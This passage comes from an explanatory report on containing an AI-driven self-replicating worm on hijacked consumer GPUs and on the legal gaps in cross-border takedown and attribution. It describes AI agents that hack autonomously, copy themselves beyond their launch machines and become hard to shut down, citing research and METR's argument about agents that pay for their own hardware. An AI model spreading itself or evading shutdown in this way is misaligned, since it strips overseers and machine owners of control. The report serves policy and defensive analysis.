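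The experiments of 2026 have made that last point out of date, and the variety of machines offers less protection against a worm that adapts to each target. Rohlf's other reasons still apply, because defenders can work together and a worm that makes hundreds of failed attempts is noisy. O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, pointed out that malware has copied itself for decades, and that nobody was known to have used a local language model to make it do so outside the laboratory.

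Others have moved closer to METR's view. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that once an agent replicates beyond the machines it was launched on, there is "no single off switch". Barnett says that some agents might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm, but that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult.

METR's argument only partly applies to a worm on hijacked consumer GPUs. The agents METR describes could pay for their hardware, so its suppliers might have no reason to remove them. A hijacked PC has an owner who would usually want the worm gone and can switch the machine off. But a worm that pays for nothing leaves no payments to trace, and its machines may belong to millions of people in many countries. With no single way to shut them all down, eradicating the worm is very hard, but containing it only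 requires enough owners and providers to act quickly.

### Who could give the orders across borders?

No authority covers all the machines a worm might infect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same gap between organisations, where no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere once self-copying agents are loose.

National courts have the clearest powers, and their orders sometimes take effect abroad. An American company runs the .com registry, so a US court order to redirect a .com name works worldwide. US courts can't compel foreign registries, so the Gameover Zeus takeover needed the cooperation of Russia's registry.

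Removing malware from foreign computers is harder still. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which about 80 countries have joined, helps police preserve evidence and request it from one another. Without the other country's permission, it lets police access data stored there only if the data is public or someone entitled to disclose it consents, and it doesn't give them the power to delete anything. Russia and China are not members. The United Nations adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024, but that also deals mainly with evidence and cooperation. It takes effect only after 40 countries have ratified it.

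The PlugX malware had reached more than 170 countries, and the French company Sekoia asked each country's authorities to decide whether to allow its removal there. Twenty-two countries showed interest, and the removal went ahead in about ten.

Some governments have given themselves wider powers. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that allows its police and armed forces to disable servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad. Another country could still treat an operation against servers on its territory as a violation of its sovereignty. The law is also better suited to disabling a few hostile servers than a million hijacked home computers.

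Emergency powers over the internet are mostly national too. A US law from 1934 lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, though lawyers dispute whether it covers the internet. The bodies that coordinate the global network avoid such decisions. On February 28, 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings. ICANN refused two days later, saying that it had no authority to impose sanctions and that its role was to keep the internet working.

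Governments would also want to know who was behind the worm. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing senior US security officials faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and found that they needed to establish who was behind it to shape the international response. If a worm has no control server, finding out could take far too long when infections double every two days. Countries could agree in advance to share samples and remove infections on their own territory before anyone knows who released the worm.
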